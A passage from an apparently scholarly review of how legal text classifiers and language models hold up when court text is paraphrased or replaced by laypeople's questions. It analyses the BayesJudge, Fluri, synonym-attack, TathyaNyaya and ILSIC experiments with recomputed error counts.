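|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 64 | 1 | 63 |
| Right, then wrong | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong, then right | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong both times | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| **Total** | **100** | **6** | **94** |

Without these six sentences, the flip rate falls from 20% to 16% (15/94). Accuracy is 73.4% (69/94) on the originals and 76.6% (72/94) on the rewordings, so the 2-point drop becomes a 3-point gain.

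For a larger test set, lawyers can check random samples of the flipped and unflipped pairs, without knowing which are which. If F is the observed flip rate, and u and v are the shares of flipped and unflipped pairs whose correct label changed, the corrected flip rate is

F(1 − u) / [F(1 − u) + (1 − F)(1 − v)].

With F = 0.20, u = 5/20 and v = 1/80, this gives the same 16%.

The correction for rewordings that change the meaning varies greatly between tests. In a medical study, *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), rewordings that changed the clinical question or reversed its meaning accounted for only 10 of 114 flips. In Faghih and colleagues' study, people judged that 92 to 98% of about 1,250 paraphrases asked exactly the same thing as the original. If the other 2 to 8% all caused flips, they could account for most of a 10% flip rate but only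 about a third of a 23% one. Nearly all the substitutions in the synonym attacks that Hauser and colleagues examined changed the meaning, so very little of the measured fragility might remain after correction.

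## Tests of fine-tuned classifiers on reworded court text

Few researchers have tested legal classifiers on reworded court text, and the two most informative experiments date from 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 experiment, researchers reworded one fact at a time in 500 human rights cases, and the effect depended heavily on which fact they chose. In 2024, researchers used software to paraphrase sentences from the overruling task, and every fully trained classifier's score fell.

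### Overruling sentences

*BayesJudge* tested four models on the overruling task: BERT, Chalkidis and colleagues' Legal-BERT, Custom Legal-BERT, and Legal-RoBERTa, a relative of RoBERTa trained on legal text. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 80% of the task's 2,400 sentences and tested it on the rest, both as the courts wrote them and as the ChatGPT paraphraser reworded them. They included the reworded sentences because complainants and litigants are often laypeople who don't use technical terms.

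| Model | F1, original | F1, reworded | Precision, original | Precision, reworded | Recall, original | Recall, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.965 | 0.803 | 0.971 | 0.929 | 0.959 | 0.707 |
| Legal-BERT | 0.973 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.727 |
| Custom Legal-BERT | 0.968 | 0.856 | 0.975 | 0.941 | 0.962 | 0.785 |
| Legal-RoBERTa | 0.878 | 0.552 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.789 | 0.388 |

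These scores are easier to interpret as counts. The paper describes five-fold cross-validation, but nearly all its figures match whole numbers of sentences in a single test set of 480, of which 242 overrule a precedent and 238 don't. On that basis, the errors were:

| Model | Missed overrulings, original | Missed overrulings, reworded | False alarms, original | False alarms, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
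| BERT | 10 | 71 | 7 | 13 |
| Legal-BERT | 5 | 66 | about 7 | 3 |
| Custom Legal-BERT | 9 | 52 | 6 | 12 |
| Legal-RoBERTa | 51 | 148 | about 2 | 4 |

After rewording, BERT missed 61 more overrulings but raised only 6 more false alarms. The paper doesn't report how many labels changed, but these increases mean that BERT changed its label on at least 67 of the 480 sentences, or 14%.

These drops are too large to be due to chance. The 95% interval for BERT's recall on the reworded sentences runs from about 65% to 76%, far below its original 96%. The differences between the three BERT models are less certain. Custom Legal-BERT missed 14 fewer reworded sentences than Legal-BERT, a gap that another training run might close or reverse. Legal-RoBERTa already missed a fifth of the overrulings in their original wording, so its very large drop may be partly due to poor training.

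Many of Legal-RoBERTa's new mistakes were also confident. It labelled 68% of the reworded sentences correctly, but its Brier score on them was 0.288, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting a probability of 0.5. The score could not have been that high if all its wrong answers had been borderline. A lawyer who checked only the uncertain predictions would have missed some of these errors.

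### Lost cue words or lost labels

The most likely explanation for the missed overrulings is that the paraphraser removed words such as "overruled" and "disapprove". These words distinguish the overruling sentences in the training data from the randomly sampled ones, so a classifier could learn to answer "does not overrule" unless it finds one. Rewording would then cause many misses but few false alarms, because a paraphraser is unlikely to add "overrule" to a sentence about a vehicle search. Legal-BERT's results closely fit this pattern, since it flagged far fewer sentences after rewording, but 98% of those it flagged were labeled as overruling.

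However, faulty paraphrases would produce the same pattern. A careless paraphrase can weaken an overruling until it no longer is one, but it is very unlikely to turn a sentence about a syringe into an overruling. If the paraphrase removed the overruling, the classifier would be right to change its answer, but the scoring would wrongly count a miss.

Faulty paraphrases could account for all of Legal-BERT's 61 extra misses only if a quarter of the 242 overruling sentences had lost their legal effect. If 24 of them (10%) had lost it, and Legal-BERT had missed all 24, its recall on the other 218 would be 81%, still well below 98%. The paper reports no human check of the paraphrases, so the number that lost their legal effect is unknown. It would help to compare the misses among sentences that kept an explicit word like "overrule" with those among sentences that dropped it.

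Some of the paper's few-shot results are stronger evidence that rewording causes classification errors. In the 15-shot setting, where the models were trained on only a handful of examples, two of the four produced many more false alarms after rewording. Custom Legal-BERT's rose from 28 to 76, and BERT's from 57 to 121. Faulty paraphrases can't easily explain these errors, because the sentences didn't overrule anything before or after rewording. The loss of cues doesn't explain them either, so these two models must have responded to some other change in wording. Legal-BERT's false alarms instead fell from about 173 to 68, while its misses rose from about 2 to 61, which left its F1 almost unchanged (0.732 and 0.737).

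Legal-RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.670 on both the original and the reworded sentences in this setting. Its accuracy did not drop because it labelled every sentence as overruling.

### "Disapprove" and "disagree" in Florida

One of the two rewordings the paper discusses changed the court's disapproval of the fourth district's decisions to disagreement with them, and its approval of "the first district in the instant case" to mere agreement with that district. The original sentence probably comes from the Florida Supreme Court, and whether the reworded version still overrules anything depends on how Florida's courts are organised.

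Florida has several district courts of appeal, each responsible for part of the state. Mattis (1990) explains in *Stare Decisis among and within Florida's District Courts of Appeal* that their decisions are the law of Florida until the state's Supreme Court overrules them. A district court's decision can bind trial courts throughout the state, but other district courts are free to reject it. Two districts can therefore give opposite answers to the same question, and the Supreme Court may then take a case to resolve the conflict.

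The Florida Supreme Court's *State v. Brown* (2009) illustrates the vocabulary. The court had already approved a Fourth District decision in another case, and it asked why it should not "quash" the conflicting Third District decision now before it. In the sentence from the overruling task, the court approves the decision before it, which is the First District's. The Fourth District's decisions presumably come from other cases, so the court disapproves them rather than quashing them. The Fourth District's rule still loses its authority, because all lower courts must follow the Supreme Court.

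The attorneys who labelled the data evidently treated disapproval as overruling. *The Right Time Matters* (2024), a paper on training language models to follow instructions, reprints another example labelled as overruling, which begins "we disapprove cooper and craven".

Disagreement alone does not overrule a decision. In *State v. Washington*, the Florida District Court of Appeal told a trial court that it was free to disagree with an appellate ruling but "duty-bound to follow it". A district court can disagree with another district's decision and isn't bound by it, but that decision still stands. The reworded sentence could therefore come from a trial judge, another district court or the Supreme Court, but it overrules the Fourth District's decisions only if the Supreme Court wrote it.

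The paraphrase removes a clue about who wrote the original. A court approves a decision that it has the power to review, so a reader of the original can tell that the writer ranks above the First District. Any court could write the paraphrase, "we agree with the first district in this case".

The label therefore still holds for someone who knows where the sentence came from, but it is doubtful given the sentence alone, which is all the classifier receives.

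The other example has a similar problem. A court declares that the opinion *Huffman* "is overruled" to the extent that it conflicts with the new decision. The researchers suggest that in real life this might be expressed as "hereby we don't accept it". But courts decline to accept opinions for many reasons, such as their coming from another state, and this usually leaves the opinion's authority intact. The new version also seems to reject the whole opinion, while the original overruled only the conflicting part.

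Neither example is in plain language. "Hereby" is a legal word, and the Florida paraphrase has as many words as the original (22) and keeps the clauses in the same order. It replaces "reasons" with "causes", which is less natural and no simpler. If these examples are typical, the experiment measured sensitivity to clumsy synonyms more than to everyday English.

### Bayesian dropout

The paper's main aim was to identify uncertain predictions so that lawyers could check them. The method builds on dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's internal units for each input. This discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. Developers normally turn dropout off after training.

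Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The program runs the same sentence through the network T times, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and averages the results:

p = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ.

Suppose five runs give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 that a sentence overrules a precedent. The average is 0.62, and the wide spread is a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

There is independent evidence that sampling of this kind helps identify errors in ordinary court text. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) compared confidence measures on ECtHR cases. In one test, LegalBERT scored 18.0 with the usual single-run probability and between 11.5 and 11.8 with measures based on repeated runs. The score combines the error rates that remain as a user discards more of the least confident predictions, so lower is better.

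The *BayesJudge* researchers made two additions to Monte Carlo dropout. They applied a squared kernel, a mathematical function that lets the classifier respond to combinations of features as well as single ones. They also replaced the fixed dropout probability of each layer i with one drawn from a Beta distribution,

pᵢ ~ Beta(α, β),

which represents prior beliefs about how often units should be off. The scores reported above all come from models with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, so a comparison with the new version shows the effect of the two additions together.

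| Model | F1, original | F1, reworded | Missed, ordinary dropout | Missed, Bayesian version | False alarms, ordinary dropout | False alarms, Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.965 | 0.875 | 71 | 43 | 13 | 14 |
| Legal-BERT | 0.979 | 0.911 | 66 | 21 | 3 | 22 |
| Custom Legal-BERT | 0.973 | 0.861 | 52 | 53 | 12 | 8 |
| Legal-RoBERTa | 0.919 | 0.799 | 148 | 63 | 4 | 27 |

The F1 columns are for the Bayesian version, and the error counts are for the reworded sentences. Legal-BERT's F1 fell by 7 points with the Bayesian version and by 14 with ordinary dropout. BERT also did better with the Bayesian version, with 28 fewer misses and only one more false alarm, while Custom Legal-BERT hardly changed.

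The Bayesian versions of Legal-BERT and Legal-RoBERTa improve partly by flagging more sentences. The Bayesian Legal-BERT flagged 243 reworded sentences, compared with 179 for the ordinary model. It made fewer errors overall (43 versus 69) but more false alarms (22 versus 3). Lowering the ordinary model's threshold below 0.5 would also have reduced misses and added false alarms, and the paper doesn't report whether the Bayesian version beats that simpler adjustment.

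This trade-off looks favourable only because half of the test sentences overrule a precedent. Zheng and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of cases overrule another case, and that those that do usually do so in one sentence. If both versions kept their error rates from the experiment on 10,000 reworded sentences, 100 of which overrule a precedent, ordinary Legal-BERT would find 73 of the 100 and raise about 125 false alarms. The Bayesian version would find 91 but raise about 915 false alarms. The Bayesian version is therefore not simply more robust, though a lawyer might still prefer it because missing an overruled precedent can have serious consequences.

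The Bayesian version's lead in accuracy also depends on the unchecked labels. Suppose some of the reworded sentences no longer overrule anything, and ordinary Legal-BERT "missed" all of them. Then 13 to 34 such sentences would be enough to cancel the lead, depending on how many of them the Bayesian version also missed. That is 5 to 14% of the 242, which is not an implausible error rate for an automatic paraphraser.

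It is also unclear why the additions help. The two parameters of a Beta prior act like counts of earlier observations. The researchers set both to 0.0001, so the prior should carry the weight of one five-thousandth of an observation, which is too little to supply useful prior knowledge. Yet they report that F1 fell by 10% when they raised both values to 0.1, even though the prior would still carry the weight of only a fifth of an observation. They don't test the kernel and the prior separately on the reworded sentences, so the improvement may come from the kernel or partly from variation between training runs.

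### Rewriting uncertain passages in heavier legal language

The researchers also tried the opposite rewording. They asked ChatGPT to make passages about which Custom Legal-BERT was uncertain more legalistic, then classified them again. Accuracy on these passages rose by 20% with the prompt "Improve the vocabulary of the passage in Legal Terms" and by 27% with a prompt asking for a passage "fully advanced in legal terms" with extended sentences. The researchers don't say whether these are percentage points.

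Paraphrasing lowered the scores in the first experiment, but another paraphrase raised them. This suggests that the direction of the change matters, as one would expect if the scores depend on register. The researchers conclude that more legal terms help because the models were pretrained on legal text.

But the selection of passages could produce much of the gain by itself. The researchers chose passages with predictions close to 0.5, where the classifier was often wrong. Some of those errors would have come from accidents of wording, which almost any rewording would remove. Suppose the classifier gets 45% of the uncertain passages right and 85% of comparable new ones. If half of the uncertainty is due to accidents of wording, a paraphrase in the same register should raise accuracy by 20 points, to about 65%.

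A fair test would paraphrase the same passages neutrally and compare the gains. The researchers could also have made the passages with confident predictions more legalistic and counted how many correct predictions became wrong. The paper reports neither control, so the 20% and 27% can't be read as gains for the classifier as a whole.

ChatGPT may also have added information. In the paper's example, the state argues that the police did not question a suspect first and warn him later "in violation of *Seibert*", a Supreme Court case on the right to silence. In the extended version, this practice is "purportedly" a violation, which adds doubt. ChatGPT also added a closing claim that the suspect's statement should be admissible "in accordance with established legal principles". Similarly, if a court writes that it can no longer follow an earlier case, ChatGPT might make the sentence more legal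 by writing "overrule", and so identify the overruling before the classifier reads the sentence.

The passage about the police doesn't overrule anything, but the classifier labelled the original as overruling. It labelled both rewrites correctly. If most of the uncertain passages were like this one, any change that pushed predictions towards "does not overrule" would have raised accuracy. Long, elaborate sentences might do that because overruling statements are often brief. The paper doesn't report how many of the uncertain passages had each label.

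The example is a 40-word sentence of legal argument, not ordinary language, although the researchers call it and the other uncertain passages "Simple Text". All of these passages came from court opinions, so the experiment can't show whether adding legal terms to a layperson's letter would help a classifier.

### One reworded fact in a human rights case

Fluri and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid changes of register. They used 500 cases from the test set of an ECtHR dataset, each labelled yes or no for whether the state had violated any article of the Convention.

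Their classifier turns each fact of a case into a vector with LEGAL-BERT. An attention layer weights and combines these vectors, then passes the result to a final layer. To save computing time, the researchers trained only the attention and final layers. Accuracy was 81.6%, close to that of a fully fine-tuned model, with precision of 0.814 and recall of 0.933.

The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo for paraphrases with "the exact same information" in "the same formal style", and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. Each test replaced one fact and left the rest of the case unchanged. In the first version of the experiment, they chose ten facts at random from each case and used three paraphrases of each, for 30 tests per case and about 15,000 in total. They left out facts shorter than 120 characters, which are hard to paraphrase, and the opening fact, which is nearly the same in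 every case. In the second version, they reworded only the fact with the highest attention weight, again in three ways.

Rewording a random fact changed the predicted label only when the original probability was close to 50%. Rewording the most-attended fact had a much larger effect, flipping the prediction in half of the cases where the classifier had predicted no violation and in 7% of those where it had predicted a violation.

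The classifier's design explains much of the difference. In simplified form, its score for a case is

z = Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ + b,

where aᵢ is the attention weight of fact i, sᵢ is how strongly that fact points to a violation, and the weights add up to one. If rewording changes s for one fact by an amount d, and the weights stay the same, z changes by aᵢd. Take d = 2. In a case with 50 equally weighted facts, each weight is 0.02 and z changes by 0.04, which would move a probability of 0.50 to 0.51. If one fact has half of all the attention, z changes by 1, enough to move a probability from 0.38 to 0.62. The first result is therefore weak evidence that the classifier understands paraphrases, since it would barely react to most changes in a single minor fact.

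The figure of one half applies only to predictions of "no violation", which are a minority of cases. The classifier's precision, recall and accuracy imply that it predicted a violation in about three quarters of the test set. If the 500 cases have the same mix, about 62 of 123 predictions of "no violation" flipped, and about 26 of 377 predictions of a violation did. The total is about 88 cases, or 18%.

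By the same estimate, about 101 of the 123 "no violation" predictions were originally correct. Even if all 22 wrong ones flipped, at least 40 flips replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The effect on overall accuracy is unknown, because some flips in each direction corrected errors.

Fluri and colleagues interpret the imbalance as a strong bias towards predicting violations. Another possible explanation is that the "no violation" predictions started closer to 50%. Comparing how often predictions flip when they start equally far from 50% would distinguish these explanations.

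Checking by hand makes these results more trustworthy than the overruling ones, although the paper mentions no legal reviewers and doesn't report how many paraphrases the researchers rejected. They acknowledge that they may have missed some that changed the meaning. In their printed example, about two applicants with little income, one paraphrase changes "the first applicant" to "the primary petitioner" and "several" plots of land to "numerous" ones. Neither change should affect whether the state violated the Convention. But "first" only numbers the applicants, while "primary" suggests that one matters more. This person would also still be "the first applicant" in the other facts of the case, so a reader might wonder whether the petitioner is someone else. Some of the instability may come from this mismatch, which consistent rewording of the whole case would avoid.

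The most-attended fact is also not necessarily the most important one in law, because its weight is specific to this classifier. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested methods for finding the passages behind a LEGAL-BERT classifier's predictions on ECtHR cases, and according to its title, legal experts disagreed with those methods. Fluri and colleagues' result shows that the classifier is sensitive to the wording of the fact it relies on most, whether or not a lawyer would rely on the same one.

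### Synonyms chosen to cause errors

*Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems* attacked several fine-tuned classifiers by searching for the most damaging wording, which neither of the previous experiments did. The attack program deletes each word in turn to find out which ones affect the prediction most. It then replaces those words with synonyms and keeps a change if it produces a wrong label and the new text is similar enough to the old one.

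| Model | ECtHR violations, before | ECtHR violations, after | US Supreme Court topics, before | US Supreme Court topics, after | Indian appeals, before | Indian appeals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.2 | 33.1 | 68.3 | 36.4 | 67.2 | 22.6 |
| Legal-BERT | 83.4 | 36.3 | 76.5 | 41.7 | 63.4 | 25.3 |
| RoBERTa | 79.3 | 36.1 | 71.7 | 41.9 | 71.3 | 38.9 |
| Hierarchical RoBERTa | 81.0 | 39.2 | 78.0 | 43.2 | 74.9 | 37.2 |

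The figures are percentages of correct labels, and the scores under attack come from 1,000 altered texts. The hierarchical model reads a whole document in overlapping pieces, while the other three read only the last 512 tokens. Legal pretraining gave little protection, and Legal-BERT did worse than RoBERTa on the Indian cases.

Two of the three tasks have a yes-or-no label, so a score of 36% is worse than guessing. Random changes to the text wouldn't cause this, but a search that stops when it finds a wrong answer can. The similarity check required a score of only 0.5 out of 1 from a general sentence model, and a long passage with a few altered words will usually score much higher, whatever the new words mean. Hauser and colleagues found that synonym attacks often change the meaning, so many of the wrong labels may have been reasonable responses to altered facts.

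### Register, wording and worst cases

The experiments differ in what they changed and in how they selected the changes.

| Experiment | What changed | Register | Selection of the change | Check on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling sentences | the whole text | slightly less formal | independent of the classifier | none reported |
| Human rights, random fact | one fact among many | same | random | by hand |
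| Human rights, most-attended fact | one influential fact | same | by attention weight | by hand |
| Synonym attack | influential words | same | search for a wrong label | loose similarity score |

None of these tests isolates the effect of register. The overruling experiment comes closest, but it has no formal paraphrases for comparison, and its printed examples are only slightly less formal than the originals. Its drops of 11 to 33 points could have been just as large if the paraphraser had used other legal synonyms.

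Fluri and colleagues offer the best evidence that wording alone matters, because their paraphrases stayed formal and someone checked them. A classifier can therefore fail on reworded court text even when the language is no closer to everyday speech. Part of any drop in performance on plain-language text probably reflects a general sensitivity to changes in wording.

Their two results and the overruling scores are consistent if the effect of rewording depends on how much of the evidence for a label it changes. An overruling sentence is short, and one verb may provide all the evidence for its label. In a human rights case, a random fact provides little of the evidence and the most-attended fact provides a lot. Rewording an entire case would change the influential fact along with the minor ones. The effects could partly cancel out, or they could add up if they all pushed the prediction towards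 a violation, as the imbalance in the flips suggests they might.

Rewording the most-attended fact is a mild worst-case test because it targets the most sensitive place in the document but uses whatever paraphrases GPT-3.5-turbo produces. The synonym attack also searches over word choices and finds far more errors, but many of its paraphrases are doubtful. The true failure rate under the worst acceptable rewording probably lies between the rates from these two tests, and measuring it would require lawyers to check the paraphrases the search finds.

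### Later tests

No one seems to have directly replicated either experiment by late 2026. In June 2026, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, a paper on legal AI for people without lawyers, said that researchers still needed to measure the effect of these users' wording in the legal domain. It relied on general studies, in which small changes such as typos lowered performance by roughly 20 to 33%.

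The closest later test gives a different result. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) presents a collection of Indian court judgments in which law students marked the facts. The task is to predict from these facts whether the court accepted the appeal. The researchers trained classifiers on the original facts and then had Llama-3-70B rewrite the 2,389 test documents in clearer and more concise language. The macro-F1 scores rose slightly for seven of the eight combinations of model and training data:

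| Training data | InLegalBERT, original | InLegalBERT, simplified | XLNet, original | XLNet, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by students, single petitions | 0.594 | 0.620 | 0.605 | 0.617 |
| Marked by students, with multiple petitions | 0.592 | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.608 |
| Marked by software, single petitions | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Marked by software, with multiple petitions | 0.549 | 0.543 | 0.591 | 0.593 |

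InLegalBERT is a BERT model trained on Indian legal text, and XLNet is a similar general-purpose model. The researchers conclude that simpler language can help models understand the facts. The largest gain in the table corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 59.3% to 61.7%. If rewording flipped 30% of the labels, this gain would be about two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance alone. Most of the other gains are small enough to be due to chance.

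However, rewording could not lower these classifiers' accuracy much, because they gained little from the facts in the first place. The courts rejected 52% of the appeals in the test set, so always predicting "rejected" would be only 7 points less accurate than InLegalBERT on the original text. Accuracy could fall much further on overruling sentences, where it was about 97% on the original text and may depend on a few words.

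Shorter text may also have contributed to the gain. The original facts averaged 865 words, more than the models can process at once, so the program split each document into overlapping pieces and combined the predictions. Shorter versions need fewer pieces, which could improve the result even if the simpler wording made no difference. The paper reports no human check of the rewritten facts. It also reports no flip rate, so many individual predictions may have changed even though the overall gain was small.

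A recent medical experiment with a similar design avoids both problems, the weak classifier and the uncertain labels. *RetiJev* (2026), a study of models that grade eye disease from clinical notes, had a language model write the notes in different words while keeping each case and its correct answer fixed. A model with 0.8 billion parameters, trained on notes in one standard wording, answered 99.6% of questions correctly on new notes in that wording, but only 83.0% on paraphrases by the same language model and 78.1% on paraphrases by a different one. A 27-billion-parameter model without this training scored lower on the standard notes (87.2%) but lost only 2.5 points on the first set of paraphrases and 3.9 on the second. The small model's loss on the first set is close to BERT's 16-point loss on the overruling sentences, which makes it more believable that much of BERT's loss was real. However,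 language models also wrote these paraphrases, and they can leave out clinical details just as they can leave out legal conditions.

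## Classifiers trained on judgments and questions from laypeople

The experiments on court text all reworded formal originals. A layperson asking for legal help instead describes events, and has to decide what to mention as well as how to phrase it.

### One dispute in three versions

Here is an invented dispute over a tenancy deposit, first as a judge might set out the facts:

> The tenant vacated the premises on 31 March, having given one month's written notice in accordance with the lease. The landlord retained the deposit of £900, alleging damage to the kitchen floor. The inventory that both parties signed at the commencement of the tenancy recorded that damage. The landlord had not registered the deposit with an authorised scheme.

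A plain-language rewording keeps all of this:

> The tenant moved out on 31 March after giving a month's written notice, as the lease required. The landlord kept the £900 deposit, claiming that the tenant had damaged the kitchen floor. But the list they both signed at the start of the tenancy already showed the damage. The landlord had not registered the deposit with an approved scheme.

The tenant's own message to an advice service might look like this:

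> My landlord won't give me my £900 back and I need it by Friday for my new flat. He's always been awful, the heating was off for two weeks in January and he did nothing. Now he says I wrecked the kitchen floor, which was like that already. I moved out in March. My friend says it counts as theft after 14 days, so can I go to the police?

| How the message differs from the judge's facts | Example | Would a paraphrase test capture it? |
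|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and sentence structure | "vacated the premises" becomes "moved out" | yes |
| Order of events | the money comes first and the move near the end | only if the paraphraser reorders sentences |
| Missing facts | the notice, the signed inventory, the unregistered deposit | no |
| Added facts | the heating, the new flat | no |
| Mistaken belief about the law | theft after 14 days | no |

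Suppose a classifier labels the judge's facts "unregistered deposit" and "unjustified deduction". Both labels still apply to the plain rewording. But a lawyer who saw only the message couldn't know that the deposit was unregistered, and might add "failure to repair" because of the heating. A classifier would be right to change its labels in the same way. A paraphrase test assumes that the correct labels stay the same, which isn't true for lay text.

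### How much laypeople leave out

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people leave out important facts when they describe a legal case. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, had two minutes to read the facts and claims of a Chinese civil case, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. Each of the 50 cases depended on two points, and legal experts had marked the facts that decided those points. The law students included 86.6% of these facts. The lay students included 68.1%, although their messages were nearly as long. At least one decisive fact was missing from 44% of the lay students' messages and 21% of the law students' messages. Real plaintiffs remember their own cases better than these students did, but they have more reason to leave out awkward facts.

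*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* describes an experiment in which laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court website. The laypeople were less effective at reporting relevant details, and retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim gave the laypeople's claims lower marks overall. There were outliers in both directions, including some laypeople who wrote good claims.

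Mistaken beliefs are harder to count. For *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), legal annotators turned 461 Chinese and US court cases into pairs of statements, one giving what the client believes and the other what the court record supports. On average, 69% of the facts in a case were in dispute. The figure for ordinary enquiries is probably lower, because these disputes all reached court and the researchers chose opinions that set out both the parties' claims and the court's findings.

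### ILSIC

*ILSIC* (Paul, Dogra and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of court text and lay text as training data. The task is to predict which provisions of Indian statutes apply to a situation. The researchers collected about 30,000 conversations from Kaanoon, a website where lawyers answer legal questions from the public. GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted the provisions that the lawyers cited, and these became the labels for each question. Filtering left 8,127 questions and over 560 provisions, each with at least three questions. A law graduate checked 50 documents by hand and found that the extraction had caught over 95% of the references.

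The court training set contains the facts from judgments of the Supreme Court and several High Courts, labeled with the provisions cited in each judgment. It has 12,930 cases averaging 711 words, while the lay training set has 5,793 questions averaging 185 words. Both sets cover the same 399 provisions.

They fine-tuned two general-purpose models, Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma-3 (12 billion), to write out a list of provisions, which a program matched to the fixed set of labels. The models therefore work as classifiers, although they are much larger than BERT. In one condition, GPT-4o-mini first rewrote the court facts in the style of a forum post. These are the results, in percent, on 757 lay questions:

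| Training data | Llama-3, micro-F1 | Llama-3, macro-F1 | Gemma-3, micro-F1 | Gemma-3, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 | 5.6 | 25.6 | 7.4 |
| Court facts | 20.0 | 6.5 | 23.1 | 8.1 |
| Court facts rewritten in lay style | 19.2 | 7.1 | 21.4 | 7.5 |
| Lay questions | 32.4 | 12.2 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Court facts, then lay questions | 32.9 | 13.1 | 34.7 | 11.0 |

Both models had a lower micro-F1 after training on court facts alone than with no training. Llama-3's recall rose from 17.6% to 23.0%, but its precision fell from 25.2% to 17.6%. Across the test set, it predicted roughly 90 more correct provisions and nearly 1,000 more wrong ones. Training on lay questions gave a micro-F1 about 12 points higher than training on court facts, with fewer than half as many examples.

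Training on court text and then on lay text helped Llama-3 slightly. Paul and colleagues also describe a modest gain for Gemma-3, but both of Gemma-3's F1 scores are a little lower than with training on lay text alone. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4.1, with no training on the task, reached a micro-F1 of 34.0 and a macro-F1 of 17.0, so it was about as good as the fine-tuned models on common provisions and better on rare ones. On the larger lay collection, scores generally fell as provisions became rarer. Across ten groups of provisions sorted by frequency, GPT-4.1 matched the fine-tuned models on the five most common groups and beat them on four of the five rarest. Fine-tuning lowered Gemma-3's micro-F1 from 29.2 to 9.3 on eight provisions that never occurred in the training data.

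Scores also tended to be lower for rarer areas of law, but were unexpectedly high for taxation. The researchers attribute this to the fact that five of the six tax provisions in the test set also occur in the training data. But the test set has only six tax questions, and the four rarest areas have 14 questions between them, so little can be concluded from the scores for the rarest areas. Family, property and criminal law account for 85% of the questions.

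### What could explain the gap

Paul and colleagues attribute the failure of training on court data to a mismatch in language, but their rewriting experiment is evidence against this. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the training text in a different register, keeping the topics, the labels and (if it followed its instructions) the relevant facts, and the micro-F1 scores fell slightly.

The researchers conclude instead that the rewritten text didn't capture how laypeople really write. This is possible because the prompt asked for clear and concise summaries, and real questions are often neither. Still, court facts and lay questions do not differ much in style by the usual measures. Sentences average 20.7 words in the court facts and 18.3 in the questions, a much smaller gap than between contracts and Simple Wikipedia.

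Missing facts make the test questions harder for every model, so they can't by themselves explain why one kind of training works better than another on the same questions. They could contribute to the difference if a model trained on full accounts handles partial ones badly. Training a model on shortened court facts would test this, but nobody seems to have tried it.

The court cases and lay questions differ in their mix of topics, even though the list of provisions is the same. The paper includes a court case and a lay question that share one provision of the Consumer Protection Act and one of the Penal Code. In the court case, an insurer refused to pay for a damaged goods vehicle because five passengers had been travelling in it. In the lay question, a retired person paid 50,000 rupees twice for a rooftop greenhouse and could then no longer reach the builders. The facts are so different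 that rewording could not turn one into the other. However, Llama-3 did worse in every area of law when trained on court cases than when trained on lay questions, and the results for Gemma-3 were similar. A different balance between areas such as family law and tax therefore can't fully explain the gap, though the disputes within each area may also differ.

The labels also differ, because a judgment cites the provisions the court had to consider, while a lawyer on a forum cites whatever will help the person take the next step. One user complained that a retired army officer was harassing women and children and that the police had done nothing. The question's only label is section 156 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which concerns police investigations. A model that answered with assault offences got no credit. The researchers say that these offences don't cover verbal harassment, but a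 model that named the right offence would also have scored zero.

The researchers also had a law graduate label 50 of the questions from scratch. The forum labels averaged 2.40 provisions per question, the graduate's labels 5.46, and the two lists combined 6.53. An average of only 2.40 + 5.46 − 6.53 = 1.33 provisions were therefore on both lists. If the graduate had been a classifier, the micro-F1 against the forum labels would have been

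2 × 1.33 / (2.40 + 5.46) ≈ 34%,

about the same as the best models. The paper describes the two sets of labels as being in good agreement, mainly because fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions on both. But the benefit of fine-tuning depends heavily on whose labels count:

| Model | Forum labels | Graduate's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, untrained | 19.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3, trained on lay questions | 29.7 | 15.0 |
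| Gemma-3, untrained | 22.0 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-3, trained on lay questions | 32.9 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 29.0 | 22.7 |

These are micro-F1 scores. Some of the drop comes from list length, because a model that lists two or three provisions can't match a list of five or six. Even so, Gemma-3's gain from training shrinks from 11 points to 1, and GPT-4.1 moves from slightly behind the trained models to well ahead. Much of what the models learned from the forum may have been which provisions its lawyers tend to cite. This is tentative, with only 50 questions and one annotator, but differences in labels and topic mix seem to contribute more to the gap than register does.

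The test set contains only lay questions, and the paper reports no scores on court facts for comparison. If the court-trained Llama-3 also scored around 20% on court facts, the problem would lie in the training rather than in the lay questions.

### Benchmarks as an upper bound

In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Andrew Lou and David Shin of Yale Law School argue that a high score on a legal benchmark is weak evidence of how well a model would serve people without lawyers. Someone with legal training has already selected the relevant facts in benchmark questions and put them in a sensible order. Lou and Shin call this work lawyering, and it leaves the model only the legal reasoning to do. The score is therefore an upper bound on performance for a person who has to describe the problem alone. About three quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve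 at least one party without a lawyer.

They also argue that the gap could widen as benchmark scores improve, because better reasoning mainly helps users who can supply the right facts. One study they cite found that reasoning training made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they lacked information.

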